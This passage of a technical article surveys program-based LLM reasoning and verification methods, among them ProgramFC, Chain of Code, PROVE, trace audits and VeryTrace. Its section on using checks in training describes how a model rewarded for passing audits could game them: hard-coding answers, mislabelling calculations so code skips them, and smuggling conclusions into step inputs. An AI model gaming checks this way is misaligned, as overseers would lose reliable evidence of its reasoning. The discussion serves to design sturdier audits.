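The wording of most of these claims shows how to split them. Pan and colleagues found that Codex had trouble when the wording didn't show this, as with the claim that Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop. The program they wanted finds when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, then uses `Verify` to check whether one date is before the other. Using a language model for that comparison is odd, since Python can compare two years without error. ProgramFC took four to five times as long to run as FLAN-T5 alone.

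### Chain of Code

ProgramFC has a fixed set of helpers. In Chain of Code, the model that writes the program can make up any helper it likes, and nobody has to define it. Li and colleagues run the program as follows:

1. Python tries to execute the next line. If it succeeds, it updates the program state.
2. If the line raises an exception, a language model receives the original question, the earlier lines and the history of the program state, and writes the next state.
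3. Python continues from that state with the following line.
4. When the program ends, the answer is the value of a variable named `answer`.

For the fruit program it helps to put the helper call on a line of its own, as Li and colleagues do. The first pass through the loop then looks like this:

| Line | Executed by | Change in program state |
|---|---|---|
| `items = {...}` | Python | six items with their quantities |
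| `total = 0` | Python | `total` is 0 |
| `for item in items:` | Python | `item` is "orange" |
| `fruit = is_fruit(item)` | Python fails, the model takes over | `fruit` is True |
| `if fruit:` | Python | none |
| `total += items[item]` | Python | `total` is 1 |

On the next pass, `item` is "violin", the model writes that `fruit` is False, and Python skips the addition. After six such handovers the total is seven.

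The placement of the call matters because the model executes the whole line that contains it. In Li and colleagues' example, `answer += is_sarcastic('you don't say')`, the model both judges whether the remark is sarcastic and does the addition. If the call were on a separate line, Python would do the addition.

In Chain of Code, any exception hands execution to the model, not only a call to a missing helper. If the program misspelled `items` as `itms`, the model would guess the next state and execution would continue, which removes one of the few automatic warnings that a Python program gives. A stricter version could hand over only calls to helpers on a declared list.

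Li and colleagues tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 kinds of task chosen because earlier language models did badly on them. The benchmark's creators had classed some as algorithmic, such as arithmetic and sorting, and the rest as language tasks. The main experiments used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and compared the full method with versions that lacked some part of it. The figures are average accuracies in percent:

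| Method | All tasks | Algorithmic | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 55 | 41 | 67 |
| Chain of thought | 72 | 71 | 74 |
| Python alone | 48 | 80 | 18 |
| Model alone, simulating the program | 57 | 50 | 63 |
| Model alone, also writing out the program state | 63 | 58 | 68 |
| Python for the whole program; if it fails, the model with program state | 82 | 95 | 70 |
| Chain of Code, line by line | 84 | 95 | 74 |

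Python alone failed on most of the language tasks because the programs called helper functions that didn't exist, and the model alone made mistakes when executing the programs. Most of the benefit came from having both available. Switching between them line by line scored only 2 points higher than a simpler version that used one or the other for the whole program. On the language tasks, Chain of Code did no better than ordinary chain of thought.

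Chain of Code's advantage over chain of thought was smaller in the harder setting where the examples in the prompt came from other tasks, with scores of 61 and 55 percent. It was also smaller with GPT-4, a better model, which scored 91 percent with Chain of Code and 88 percent with chain of thought when the examples came from the same task.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The best models have since reached near-perfect scores on many BIG-Bench Hard tasks, and researchers have built a harder successor, BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Scores on that benchmark are rising too. The 31-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 scores 74.4 percent, compared with 19.3 percent for Gemma 3. The comparison between Python alone and the model alone is still informative because it concerns how the work is divided between them, not how good a particular model is.

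### How errors add up

If each call is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* calls are all correct with probability *pⁿ*. At 95 percent accuracy per call, that probability is 0.735 for six calls and 0.358 for twenty. For all twenty to be correct 90 percent of the time, each call would need to be about 99.5 percent accurate.

Errors compounding across steps may explain a result in *Less Is More* (2026), which tested chatbots on questions about software code. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, an agent that chose and called tools over several steps got 25.0 percent of results right, compared with 58.3 percent for an alternative approach. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and five steps that are each 90 percent accurate would all succeed only 59 percent of the time. But the experiment didn't isolate this effect, and the agents had other problems, such as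 repeatedly calling tools without getting closer to an answer.

Real errors are seldom independent. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, points out that a chain does better than the formula predicts when its errors cluster on the same hard cases, and worse when they are spread out. If six calls are each wrong in 5 percent of runs, but no two are ever wrong in the same run, all six are right in 1 − 6 × 0.05, or 70 percent, of runs. If they are always wrong together, all six are right in 95 percent of runs. For twenty calls, the range is 0 to 95 percent.

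Errors can cluster when several answers depend on the meaning of one word. A model that uses "fruit" in the botanical sense, for example, will accept peppers, tomatoes and cucumbers as fruit, so one decision produces three apparent errors. In ProgramFC, errors can also spread from one call to the next. If `Question` returns the wrong director, the next `Verify` call may correctly answer a question about the wrong person.

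The program can print the right verdict even when a call returns a wrong answer. If `Question` returns Steven Spielberg, the program still prints False, because he wasn't born in Canada either. If it returns Denis Villeneuve, who was born in Quebec, the program wrongly prints True. The formula gives the probability that every call is right, and a correct program prints the right verdict at least that often. The chance of a right verdict may therefore be a little higher than 0.735, but the chance that the reasons behind it are all right is no higher.

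### Typed returns and attached evidence

One remedy is to specify the type of value that a helper may return. Otherwise, if a model replies with the text "False" and the program uses it directly in an `if`, Python silently treats the condition as true, because any non-empty text counts as true. The programs in Chain of Code often specify a return type such as `bool`, which allows only True and False. The comparison at the end of `fruit_by_model` is a cruder remedy that turns every reply other than "True" into False, including "Yes". Rejecting an unexpected reply such as "Yes" and asking again would be safer.

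Another remedy is to make the helper attach evidence for its answer, such as a rule or passage. In a pilot study of value-added tax on cross-border sales, Santos had a model make five decisions for each of 40 artificial cases, including which country's rules applied and whether the supplier or the customer had to account for the tax. The model had to return each decision in a fixed format with a reference to a rule. Software then checked the format, whether the reference was present and whether the decision agreed with the cited rule.

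Santos compared five ways of organising the work, with 200 runs of each. Depending on the arrangement, 98.5 to 100 percent of runs passed every check, but only 72 to 83 percent of the final answers were right. In the arrangement with the lowest accuracy, all 200 runs passed, although 56 gave wrong answers. Santos also replaced one record per case with a wrong one that had the correct format and a plausible citation. This lowered accuracy in all four arrangements where a controlling program distributed the decisions, and lowered it most where the program had split the work finely. The study is small, but any format check has this weakness, because a wrong True has the same format as a right one.

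Evidence helps more when the helper has it before answering. On FEVEROUS-S, ProgramFC scored 59.7 from memory, 68.1 with search results and 92.7 with the right documents. Evidence made a far larger difference than the program itself did on the same claims. It also lets a reader check whether the passage supports the answer.

### Repeated and independent calls

A program can also send a model the same question several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced one move and the resulting position. For each move, the system sampled replies until one answer had appeared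 three more times than any other, and it completed the puzzle without a mistake.

If a single reply is right with probability *p* above one half, and all the wrong replies agree with each other (the worst case), the answer that first gets *k* votes ahead is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

For *p* = 0.95 and *k* = 3, this probability is 0.99985. The probability that twenty such calls are all right would rise from 0.358 to 0.997, and each call would need about 3.3 replies on average.

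Voting works only if the errors are random. If a helper is right 95 percent of the time and its errors are random, voting nearly eliminates them, but if it always gets the same 5 percent of questions wrong, voting doesn't help. The Hanoi model's errors were mostly random. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, Meyerson and colleagues found no step that went wrong both times. The model's task was also easy, since the prompt contained the strategy and each position had one correct next move. But a model that misunderstands a question like whether a pepper is a fruit will probably misunderstand it on every call.

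In the Hanoi experiment, fewer steps had two wrong votes in a row when the system discarded badly formatted or very long replies than when it repaired the formatting and kept the replies. A malformed reply was a sign that the model had become confused, so repairing it removed evidence that the answer might be wrong.

Asking different models may not give independent answers, because their errors are often correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

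*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so on about 14 percent of questions, some model gave the right answer but was outvoted.

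Agreement between models is weak support for a helper's answer, because models can share misconceptions. Disagreement is more useful because it shows which calls need checking. A second answer from a different kind of source, such as a database, is more likely to expose a misconception that the models share.

### Many small questions

An overseer, whoever decides whether to accept the result, gets a list of small questions instead of one large one, and often only some of them matter. To confirm that the claim about *Interstellar* is false, the overseer only needs to check that Nolan directed the film and that he wasn't born in Canada, since Cameron's birthplace makes no difference. If the program had printed True, the overseer would need to check all three answers.

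Breaking a solution into small questions for a model doesn't automatically produce confidence in the whole. *Checking reasoning steps*, part of a programming tutorial by the AI research organisation Ought, has a model judge a four-step solution to a problem about sharing 96 cookies among 16 people. For each step, the model estimates the probability that it is correct, assuming that the earlier ones are. The solution is right, but the estimates were 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83, so the estimated probability that every step is correct, their product, is only 0.18. Ought leaves it as an exercise to explain how one could then be confident in an answer. A partial remedy is to ask a model less often. Python can divide 96 by 16, and a step settled by ordinary code doesn't lower the product.

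The remaining questions must also make sense on their own, and some of ProgramFC's didn't. One call asked `Verify` whether "this album" had inspired an award-winning musical, without naming the album. Another program put an entire claim about the composer Richard Strauss into a single call, so there was nothing smaller to check. Chain of Code has the same problem when it recommends a film. Its program stores the options and then calls `get_most_similar_movie`, which leaves the model to make the whole judgement in one step.

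Even a good division usually leaves one call that depends on all the others. In Santos's tax study, the last decision used the results of the four before it. When five separate workers each made one decision, 46 of the 200 runs gave a wrong answer, and in 39 of those the first mistake was in the last decision. In those 39 runs, an overseer who checked only the four earlier records would have found nothing wrong.

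## Checking the steps of the chain

When a chain is written as a program, software can do part of the overseer's work. It can compare the program's output with an answer reached in prose, confirm that no required step is missing, and recompute each sum. A person or a model still needs to judge the steps that depend on meaning.

### PROVE: programs as a filter on answers

A majority vote over several solutions to the same problem fails when the most common answer is wrong. Toh, Ghosal and Poria (2024), in *Not All Votes Count!*, therefore filter the solutions before the vote. Their method, PROVE, works as follows:

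1. A model writes 16 solutions to a maths problem in ordinary language.
2. A model, usually a different one, translates each solution into a Python program, and the interpreter runs it.
3. PROVE discards every solution whose answer differs from the output of its program.
4. The most common answer among the remaining solutions wins. If none remain, all 16 solutions vote.

In an invented problem, a baker makes 48 rolls, sells a quarter of them in the morning and half of the rest in the afternoon. How many are left? The answer is 18, but a careless reader might take "half of the rest" to mean half of all the rolls and answer 12. Suppose seven solutions make this mistake, six are right, and three miscalculate 48 − 12 as 38 and answer 19. The vote counts below are also invented.

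| Answer | Votes without filtering | Votes after filtering, if most translations correct the misreading | Votes after filtering, if every translation keeps the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 18 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 19 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Without the filter, 12 wins. The filter removes the three miscalculations in both cases, because the interpreter subtracts correctly. It changes the winner to 18 only if the translator reads the question better than the solutions did. A translator that follows a mistaken solution closely would write this:

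```python
rolls = 48
morning = rolls // 4
afternoon = rolls // 2
print(rolls - morning - afternoon)
```

The third line should halve `rolls - morning`. The program prints 12, which matches the solution, so the solution passes. A match is good evidence that the arithmetic is right, but weak evidence that the solution answers the question, because the translator works from the solution and can easily copy its misreading of the question.

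Toh and colleagues tested 13 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on eight sets of maths problems. PROVE raised accuracy over the best unfiltered voting method by 0.5 to 18.2 percentage points on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, and by 1.0 to 9.4 points on harder competition problems. It made no difference in 10 of the 104 combinations of model and dataset, and never lowered accuracy.

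The largest gain was for Llama-2-7B, whose accuracy on school maths rose from 41.3 to 59.5 percent. But Phi-3-mini, a much better model that solves about 86 percent of the same problems by itself, translated the solutions. Some of the gain therefore probably came from Phi-3-mini being better at the problems. When Phi-3-mini translated its own solutions, accuracy rose only from 92.2 to 93.1 percent. For the competition problems, the translator was GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the 13 models.

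In a separate test on school maths, 97.3 percent of correct solutions had a matching program, but so did 33.9 percent of wrong ones. At these rates, if half of a model's solutions are right, a matching program raises the probability that a solution is right from 50 to 74 percent. If only a fifth are right, the probability rises from 20 to 42 percent.

Most of the errors that remained after filtering with PROVE were misunderstandings of the problem. Toh and colleagues examined 50 problems that a small Llama model got wrong both with and without PROVE. Calculation errors accounted for 20 percent of the failures without PROVE and none with it, while the share of misunderstandings rose from 68 to 82 percent.

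### Program Trace Prompting

PROVE compares only final answers, so a solution with a bad step and a lucky ending can pass. To examine the steps, software has to know where each one begins and what it used. Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, get this information by having a model write its reasoning as the trace of a Python program, even though no such program exists. For the claim that Serena Williams hit a home run, the trace could look like this:

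```text
Calling sport_for('Serena Williams')...
...sport_for returned 'tennis'
Calling sport_for('hit a home run')...
...sport_for returned 'baseball'
Calling consistent_sports('tennis', 'baseball')...
...consistent_sports returned False
```

In Program Trace Prompting, the model writes every line of the trace, including the returned values. Its prompt contains a few example traces and, for each function, a name, a description and the types of its inputs and output. Because no interpreter runs the code, the method works for steps that nobody could program, but there is no guarantee that each value follows from the code.

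On the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a Claude Sonnet model from 2024 averaged 86.4 percent with these traces and 85.5 percent with an ordinary chain of thought. It did significantly better with the traces on three tasks and worse on two, and several smaller models did worse with them overall. The Sonnet model invented no function names, and 99.3 percent of its calls were well formed.

Cohen and Cohen then read the traces that led to wrong answers. In 77.8 percent of them, a step returned a wrong value, for example by naming the wrong sport for a player. In the other 22.2 percent, they found no step with a clearly wrong output, but the steps were inconsistent with each other. Most often, the model had copied a value from the wrong place, as if it had called `consistent_sports('baseball', 'baseball')` after finding that Williams plays tennis. An interpreter can't miscopy a value, although a program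 can name the wrong variable.

These mismatches were most common in tasks where the sequence of steps varied a lot from question to question. The number of steps made almost no difference. The model had probably failed to infer the right procedure from the few examples in its prompt.

The trace also doesn't prove that a step used only its stated inputs, because the model can draw on everything it has already written. Cohen and Cohen demonstrated this by removing the first input from `consistent_sports`, which left it with one sport and nothing to compare it with. Accuracy barely changed, going from 5 errors on 190 questions to 3. The model had evidently taken the missing sport from earlier in the trace.

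They next ran the broken step in isolation, giving the model only the one input, then put the new result into the trace and let the model continue from there. The new result matched the original in 56.8 percent of cases, yet 97.4 percent of final answers were still right. The model often called `consistent_sports` again, and this second call could use the earlier text. The problem was therefore visible only in the mismatched results and the extra steps, not in the final accuracy.

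In a wider test with unbroken steps, replacing a step's result with the one it gave in isolation noticeably changed the rest of the trace for 3 of 25 steps in language tasks, though restarting the trace may have caused one of those changes. Of seven steps in algorithmic tasks, one clearly relied on hidden context, another probably did, and three were unclear. A step that passes this test may still rely on context in untested cases.

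Isolation also lowered the model's accuracy. On 16 steps that ordinary code could check, the model was right 97.5 percent of the time within a full trace and 91.0 percent in isolation. ProgramFC's helpers always run in isolation, without access to the rest of the program.

### Auditing the sequence of steps

In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write such traces without examples in its prompt. The model first learned to imitate traces written by Claude. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct answers in the right format.

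The main test was a revised version of the MedCalcBench benchmark, in which the model has to work out medical scores from a patient's notes. Some scores come from a formula, and others from a list of rules, each of which can add points. The model got 83.6 percent of the formula questions and 43.2 percent of the rule questions right. The same base model, trained in a similar way to reason in prose, got 75.9 and 38.4 percent. Across ten benchmarks the two were almost equal, at 59.9 and 59.1 percent, so the format reduced accuracy little, if at all.

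It also makes automatic audits possible. An audit is a short test of a finished trace, much like the tests that programmers write for their code. This simplified one looks for skipped rules:

```python
rules = trace[0]["output"]["rules"]
evaluated = [step for step in trace if step["name"] == "evaluate_rule"]
assert len(evaluated) == len(rules)
```

The first line takes the list of rules that the model extracted from the question. The second collects the steps in which the model evaluated a rule, and the third stops with an error if the number of steps differs from the number of rules. The audit would miss a trace in which the model evaluated one rule twice and skipped another, and it doesn't check whether any evaluation was right.

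Leng and colleagues wrote a set of audits by hand and compared the accuracy of traces that failed and passed them. All figures here are percentages:

| Questions | What the audit requires | Traces that failed | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | One evaluation step per rule | 14.0 | 21 | 47 |
| Rules | A data lookup for every rule | 13.4 | 22 | 47 |
| Rules | Correct sum of all the points | 20.3 | 26 | 48 |
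| Formulas | Well-formatted result | 22.0 | 77 | 86 |
| Formulas | Exactly correct arithmetic | 49.0 | 84 | 83 |

On the rule questions, a failed audit was strong evidence that the answer was wrong, but a pass was only weak evidence that it was right, since more than half of the answers with a passing trace were still wrong. On the formula questions, almost half of the traces contained inexact arithmetic, but this had no visible effect on accuracy. Many of these failures were probably harmless rounding, because the audit requires exact equality while the benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance.

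Writing audits by hand takes work for each new task. Leng and colleagues also tried a learned audit, which reduces each trace to its sequence of step names and estimates how typical that sequence is. This doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. On the formula questions, accuracy was 97 percent for the most typical third of traces and 72 percent for the least typical third. On the rule questions, the figures were 57 and 32 percent.

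A version that ignored the order of the steps did about as well. The learned audit may mostly single out long traces, since every added step tends to make a sequence less probable, and questions that need more steps are often harder. The pattern also didn't hold when Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the rule questions. Its most typical traces were less accurate than its least typical ones, although the difference could be due to chance. A typical trace can be wrong if the model often makes the same mistake.

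Finding suspicious traces didn't help much with fixing them. Leng and colleagues used the learned audit to decide which rule questions should get additional attempts, up to five per question. Accuracy was 46.8 percent with this method, 45.3 percent when every question got five attempts, and 44.2 percent with a single attempt. The method used 45 percent fewer attempts than giving every question five, but retrying may have helped little because the flagged questions were too hard for the model.

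### VeryTrace: what code checks and what a model checks

Counting steps says nothing about whether they are correct. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, check the content of each step, with code where possible and a language model elsewhere. VeryTrace translates a finished chain of thought into steps of four types. "Assume" brings in a premise, "compute" assigns a value to a variable, "deduce" draws an inference, and "conclude" gives the answer. The baker's problem could look like this:

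| Step | Type | Content | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | assume | "The rest" means the rolls left after the morning | model |
| 2 | compute | `morning = rolls / 4`, which gives 12 | code |
| 3 | deduce | If the baker sells half of the rest, the other half is left | model |
| 4 | compute | `left = (rolls - morning) / 2`, which gives 18 | code |
| 5 | conclude | 18 rolls are left | model |

Code recomputes every assignment from the current program state and compares the result with the value in the trace. It also confirms that each step cites only facts or earlier steps, which rules out circular arguments. After every step, it tests any constraints from the problem that can be written as code, such as a square that a robot must not enter. The model checks the remaining constraints, which can only be stated in words. It also checks whether assumptions fit the problem and whether inferences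 follow from their premises.

The solving model has to name the form of each deduction, such as "if A then B; A; therefore B". A catch-all form covers all other inferences. When a check fails, the model gets a report that identifies the faulty step, and can revise its solution up to five times.

The translator could hide an error by leaving out a constraint that the solution violates. VeryTrace therefore has a model list the facts, assumptions and constraints before it sees the solution. This precaution is incomplete because the model is also instructed to add the solution's own assumptions when it later translates the solution. If a solution wrongly assumes that the baker sold half of all 48 rolls, that assumption can enter the trace, and every later calculation will be correct. The wrong answer can then be caught only if the model rejects the assumption.

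Zhong and colleagues compared VeryTrace with Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions to check its own answer. These are the results, in percent, when the same Qwen model with 80 billion parameters did all the solving, translating and judging:

| Task | No verification | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 83.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Robot planning | 60.3 | 70.0 | 89.3 |
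| Family relationships | 36.0 | 70.3 | 70.0 |

The planning result is the most convincing, because it rests on 300 trials and the gain is large. The maths set has only 30 problems, and VeryTrace solved two more than the model without verification and one more than Chain-of-Verification. With Llama 3.3 as the solver, VeryTrace raised accuracy in maths from 3.3 to 26.7 percent. But the stronger Qwen model still checked the reasoning and explained the errors, so the format probably accounts for only part of the gain.

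Code did 80.7 percent of the checks on "compute" steps in maths problems, but only 2.8 percent in problems about family relationships. When Zhong and colleagues had the model do all of the code's checks instead, accuracy fell from 90.0 to 83.3 percent in maths and from 82 to 77 percent on the largest planning problems. It rose by one point on the smallest planning problems and fell by 1.5 points on family relationships. Checking with code seems to help most when a problem has many calculations or changes of state to track.

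In a separate test on school maths solutions, VeryTrace accepted 9.7 percent of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4 percent of the sound ones. PROVE accepted 33.9 percent of faulty solutions, but its test used different solutions and models.

None of these checks looks up facts about the world. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) adds a web search to a similar design. In its example, a model states that the Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1992 and subtracts 1992 from 2025 to find out how long ago that was. A logical check with Z3 can approve the subtraction because it follows from the premise, but the launch was in 1990, and the search is meant to catch that error. If the search finds no evidence or conflicting evidence, the system flags the statement for a person to review, so it will also flag some true but obscure statements.

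### Natural Program and the Last Letters task

A model can check steps one at a time even when they are written in English rather than code. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) uses an English format called Natural Program. The solving model numbers the facts in the question and then its own steps, listing after each step the facts and earlier steps it relies on. The checking model receives one step and the premises it cites, and checks whether the step follows from them.

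Ling and colleagues preferred English because they thought code was too limited to express words like "likely", moral reasoning, or "all" and "some". The last objection is too strong, because a loop can handle "all" and "some" for any finite list, as in the library program.

They tested the method with GPT-3.5, using about 50 sound and 50 faulty chains from each of six datasets:

| What the checking model sees | Sound chains accepted | Faulty chains caught |
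|---|---|---|
| The whole chain of thought at once | 97% | 7% |
| One step, with all available premises | 66% | 48% |
| One step, with only the cited premises | 85% | 54% |

When GPT-3.5 was given a whole chain to check, it approved almost everything. Single steps were easier for it to judge, especially without irrelevant premises. On school maths, the method accepted 84 percent of sound chains and caught 84 percent of faulty ones. GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards, so these rates are better evidence of the value of splitting up the work than of how well a model can check reasoning today.

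The method failed on Last Letters, a task that asks for the last letter of each word in a list, joined together. "Ada Lovelace" gives "ae". The checking model accepted 96 percent of the sound chains but caught only 6 percent of the faulty ones, which makes it about as accurate as a coin toss. When Ling and colleagues removed the worked example from the checking prompt, the model accepted only 12 percent of the sound chains and caught 80 percent of the faulty ones. Its verdict evidently depended more on the prompt than on the chain. They suspect that the task is hard to check because each step builds on all the previous ones. In Python, one line does the whole task:

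```python
"".join(word[-1] for word in words)
```

Filtering out rejected chains before a vote slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers. On school maths problems where the vote was close, the filter removed 46.2 percent of the chains with right answers and 40.6 percent of those with wrong answers. But 76.3 percent of the removed chains with right answers did contain faulty reasoning, so the filter worked better than the drop in accuracy suggests. In one such chain, the model correctly worked out April's rainfall from March's but didn't cite the figure for March.

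Like PROVE, Natural Program can fail to catch a misread question. In one problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, her parents give her more pennies, and the task is to find how many pennies she has now. The model converted the quarters into 250 pennies and added them to the 17. The conversion is correct and the step cites its premise, so the checking model didn't flag it, but the question was about penny coins, so the quarters should not have been counted.

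### Using the checks in training

Training that rewards only right answers also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach them. Leng and colleagues describe a trace in which the model uses the wrong patient measurement, skips a rule and doesn't check a unit, yet gets the correct score. An audit could penalise skipped rules like this one in millions of traces without a person labelling them. They suggest this use but didn't try it, and the reward in their experiments depended only on the answer and the format.

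An audit that predicts errors now may stop doing so once a model is rewarded for passing it. A model can pass an audit more often than another model and still answer fewer questions correctly. This happened on the rule questions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model that wrote traces after seeing two examples. It failed the audit that checks for one evaluation per rule in 1.6 percent of traces, compared with 14.0 percent for the specially trained model, but it answered only 31.1 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 43.2 percent. Its traces had the right structure, but it often carried out the individual steps incorrectly.

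A model could satisfy the other checks in similar ways. If training rewarded agreement between a solution and its program, a program with a hard-coded answer would always earn the reward. A learned audit would favour the most common sequence of steps, even for a patient who needs a different one. In VeryTrace, a model could label a doubtful calculation as a catch-all deduction. Code would then never recompute it, and training would favour whatever persuades the checking model, whether or not it is true.

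Running each step in isolation makes cheating harder, because the output has to be recoverable from the stated inputs. A model could still slip the conclusion into the inputs, for example by calling `consistent_sports` with the text "tennis, which is not baseball". The test also takes many model calls, since the traces in Cohen and Cohen's experiments averaged 11 to 12 steps and each step needs its own call. Feedback from a theorem prover would leave fewer loopholes in the proof, but the formal statement could still misrepresent the original claim.

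A sensible precaution would be to use some audits in training and keep others for evaluation. If a model passes more of the training audits but does no better on the held-out ones, it has probably learned to satisfy particular audits without reasoning more soundly. Even the held-out audits would miss a misreading of the question that leaves every step valid, so people would still need to compare a sample of traces with the original questions.

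## What a run establishes and what a proof establishes

Even a faithful program that passes every audit computes only one result from one set of values, whereas a proof covers every situation where the premises hold. This difference hardly matters for a claim about a single bag of fruit, but for many other claims it determines whether the program's output answers the question.

### Missing information

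Suppose that Anne is kind, and that whoever is kind and quiet is nice. Is Anne nice? A program could keep a set of names for each quality:

```python
kind = {"Anne"}
quiet = set()
nice = {person for person in kind if person in quiet}
print("Anne" in nice)
```

This prints False, because Anne isn't in the set of quiet people. In first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some", the same problem looks like this:

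```text
Kind(anne)
∀x (Kind(x) ∧ Quiet(x) → Nice(x))
Question: Nice(anne)?
```

Here ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", and → means "if ... then". Anne could be both quiet and nice, or neither, without contradicting the premises. The right answer to whether she is quiet is therefore "not determined".

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a solver such as Z3 can reach this answer. Testing the premises together with the claim's denial, as Ansari and Liza did, shows only whether the premises entail the claim. A second test combines the premises with the claim itself, and if that combination is impossible, the premises contradict the claim. In Anne's case both combinations are possible, so the premises neither entail the claim nor contradict it.

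The Python program printed False because of the closed-world assumption, which treats a missing record as a "no". This is reasonable when the records are complete. A library's system lists every loan, so a member with no overdue loan on record has nothing overdue. Most collections of facts are less complete. One of Chen and Tanaka-Ishii's illustrative programs stores three properties of aspirin (it relieves pain, fever and inflammation) and prints "No" if the property in question isn't on the list. If we changed the question to whether aspirin is an antiplatelet drug, the program would print "No", although many heart patients take it for that effect.

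The assumption also makes answers provisional. If we learn that Anne is quiet and add her to the set, the program's answer changes from False to True. In ordinary logic, a new premise never cancels a conclusion that already followed, so the answer would change from "not determined" to "yes".

A third truth value repairs the program. Python's `None` can stand for "unknown":

```python
facts = {("Anne", "kind"): True}

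def is_nice(person):
    if facts.get((person, "kind")) and facts.get((person, "quiet")):
        return True
    return facts.get((person, "nice"))

print(is_nice("Anne"))
```

`facts.get` returns None for anything that isn't in the dictionary, so the program prints None. If the last line of the function returned False, the program would count everyone who isn't quiet as not nice, which doesn't follow from the rule.

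The repair requires someone to record every "no" explicitly, since a missing value no longer counts as one. Python's operators also don't treat None as "unknown". Because `not None` is True, a rule carelessly written as "people who are not quiet are loud" would make Anne loud.

A less obvious cost is that the program misses conclusions that hold either way. Add the rule that whoever is kind and *not* quiet is nice. Anne must now be nice, because one of the two rules applies to her whether she is quiet or not. But a program that carefully waits for a known value before applying either rule still returns None. To find the conclusion, it has to try both possibilities. Here is that approach for the original problem:

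```python
possible = set()
for quiet in (True, False):
    for nice in (True, False):
        if not quiet or nice:  # the rule, given that Anne is kind
            possible.add(nice)
```

The loop goes through four combinations and keeps the three that fit the rule. `possible` ends up containing both True and False, so the premises don't determine the answer. If `possible` contained only True, the premises would entail that Anne is nice. If it were empty, the premises would contradict each other. This works well for a few unknowns, but each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, so 20 facts give 1,048,576.

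### Using a rule backwards

If it rains, the ground is wet. The ground is dry. In logic, it follows that it isn't raining:

```text
Rain → Wet
¬Wet
Therefore: ¬Rain
```

The symbol ¬ means "not". To prove the conclusion, suppose that it is raining. Then the ground is wet, which contradicts the second premise, so the supposition was false. A direct translation into Python can't make this inference:

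```python
ground_wet = False
if raining:
    ground_wet = True
```

The second line needs a value for `raining`, which is what we want to find out. Without one, Python stops with an error. If we set it to False, we have supplied the conclusion ourselves. If we set it to True, the program overwrites the observation that the ground is dry and ends normally, without reporting the inconsistency.

A programmer can add the missing direction as a second conditional, which sets `raining` to False if the ground is dry, but every rule needs this treatment. The rule about Anne has two conditions and needs three conditionals: one to infer that a kind, quiet person is nice, one to infer that a kind person who isn't nice isn't quiet, and one to infer that a quiet person who isn't nice isn't kind. The programmer could also easily add a direction that the rule doesn't support, such as inferring rain from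 wet ground when a sprinkler may have wet it.

Declarative languages avoid much of this work, because the programmer states how the quantities are related and leaves the order of the steps to the software. Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi (2024), in *Reliable Reasoning Beyond Natural Language*, had language models write such descriptions in Prolog, a logic programming language. In one puzzle, the task is to find a four-digit number that ends in an odd digit. The digits must decrease from left to right and add up to 20, one must be four times another, and the middle two must differ by more than 3. Reasoning in prose, GPT-4 answered 9731 on the grounds that 3 is four times 1. When it wrote the conditions as Prolog constraints, Prolog searched for digits that satisfied them all and found 9821.

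Ordinary Prolog rules also treat whatever Prolog can't prove as false, so switching to a logic language doesn't automatically remove the closed-world assumption.

### One group and every group

The gap between what a run establishes and what a proof establishes is widest for general claims. Chen and Tanaka-Ishii's ICRAG system also wrote Python programs for problems that required a mathematical proof, including one about the theorem that every quotient of an abelian group is abelian.

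A group is a collection of elements with an operation, such as addition, that has a neutral element and can always be undone. It is abelian if the order doesn't matter, so that x + y = y + x. An example is a clock with the hours 0, 1, 2 and 3, where 3 + 2 wraps around to 1. To form a quotient, we sort the elements into classes and add the classes instead of the elements. The smaller group {0, 2} splits the clock into two classes, {0, 2} and {1, 3}.

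ICRAG's program tests exactly this one example. Condensed, the test is:

```python
A = [0, 1, 2, 3]
B = [0, 2]
classes = {frozenset(a + b for b in B) for a in A}
reps = [min(c) for c in classes]
abelian = all(x + y in reps for x in reps for y in reps)
print("A / B is abelian." if abelian else "A / B is not abelian.")
```

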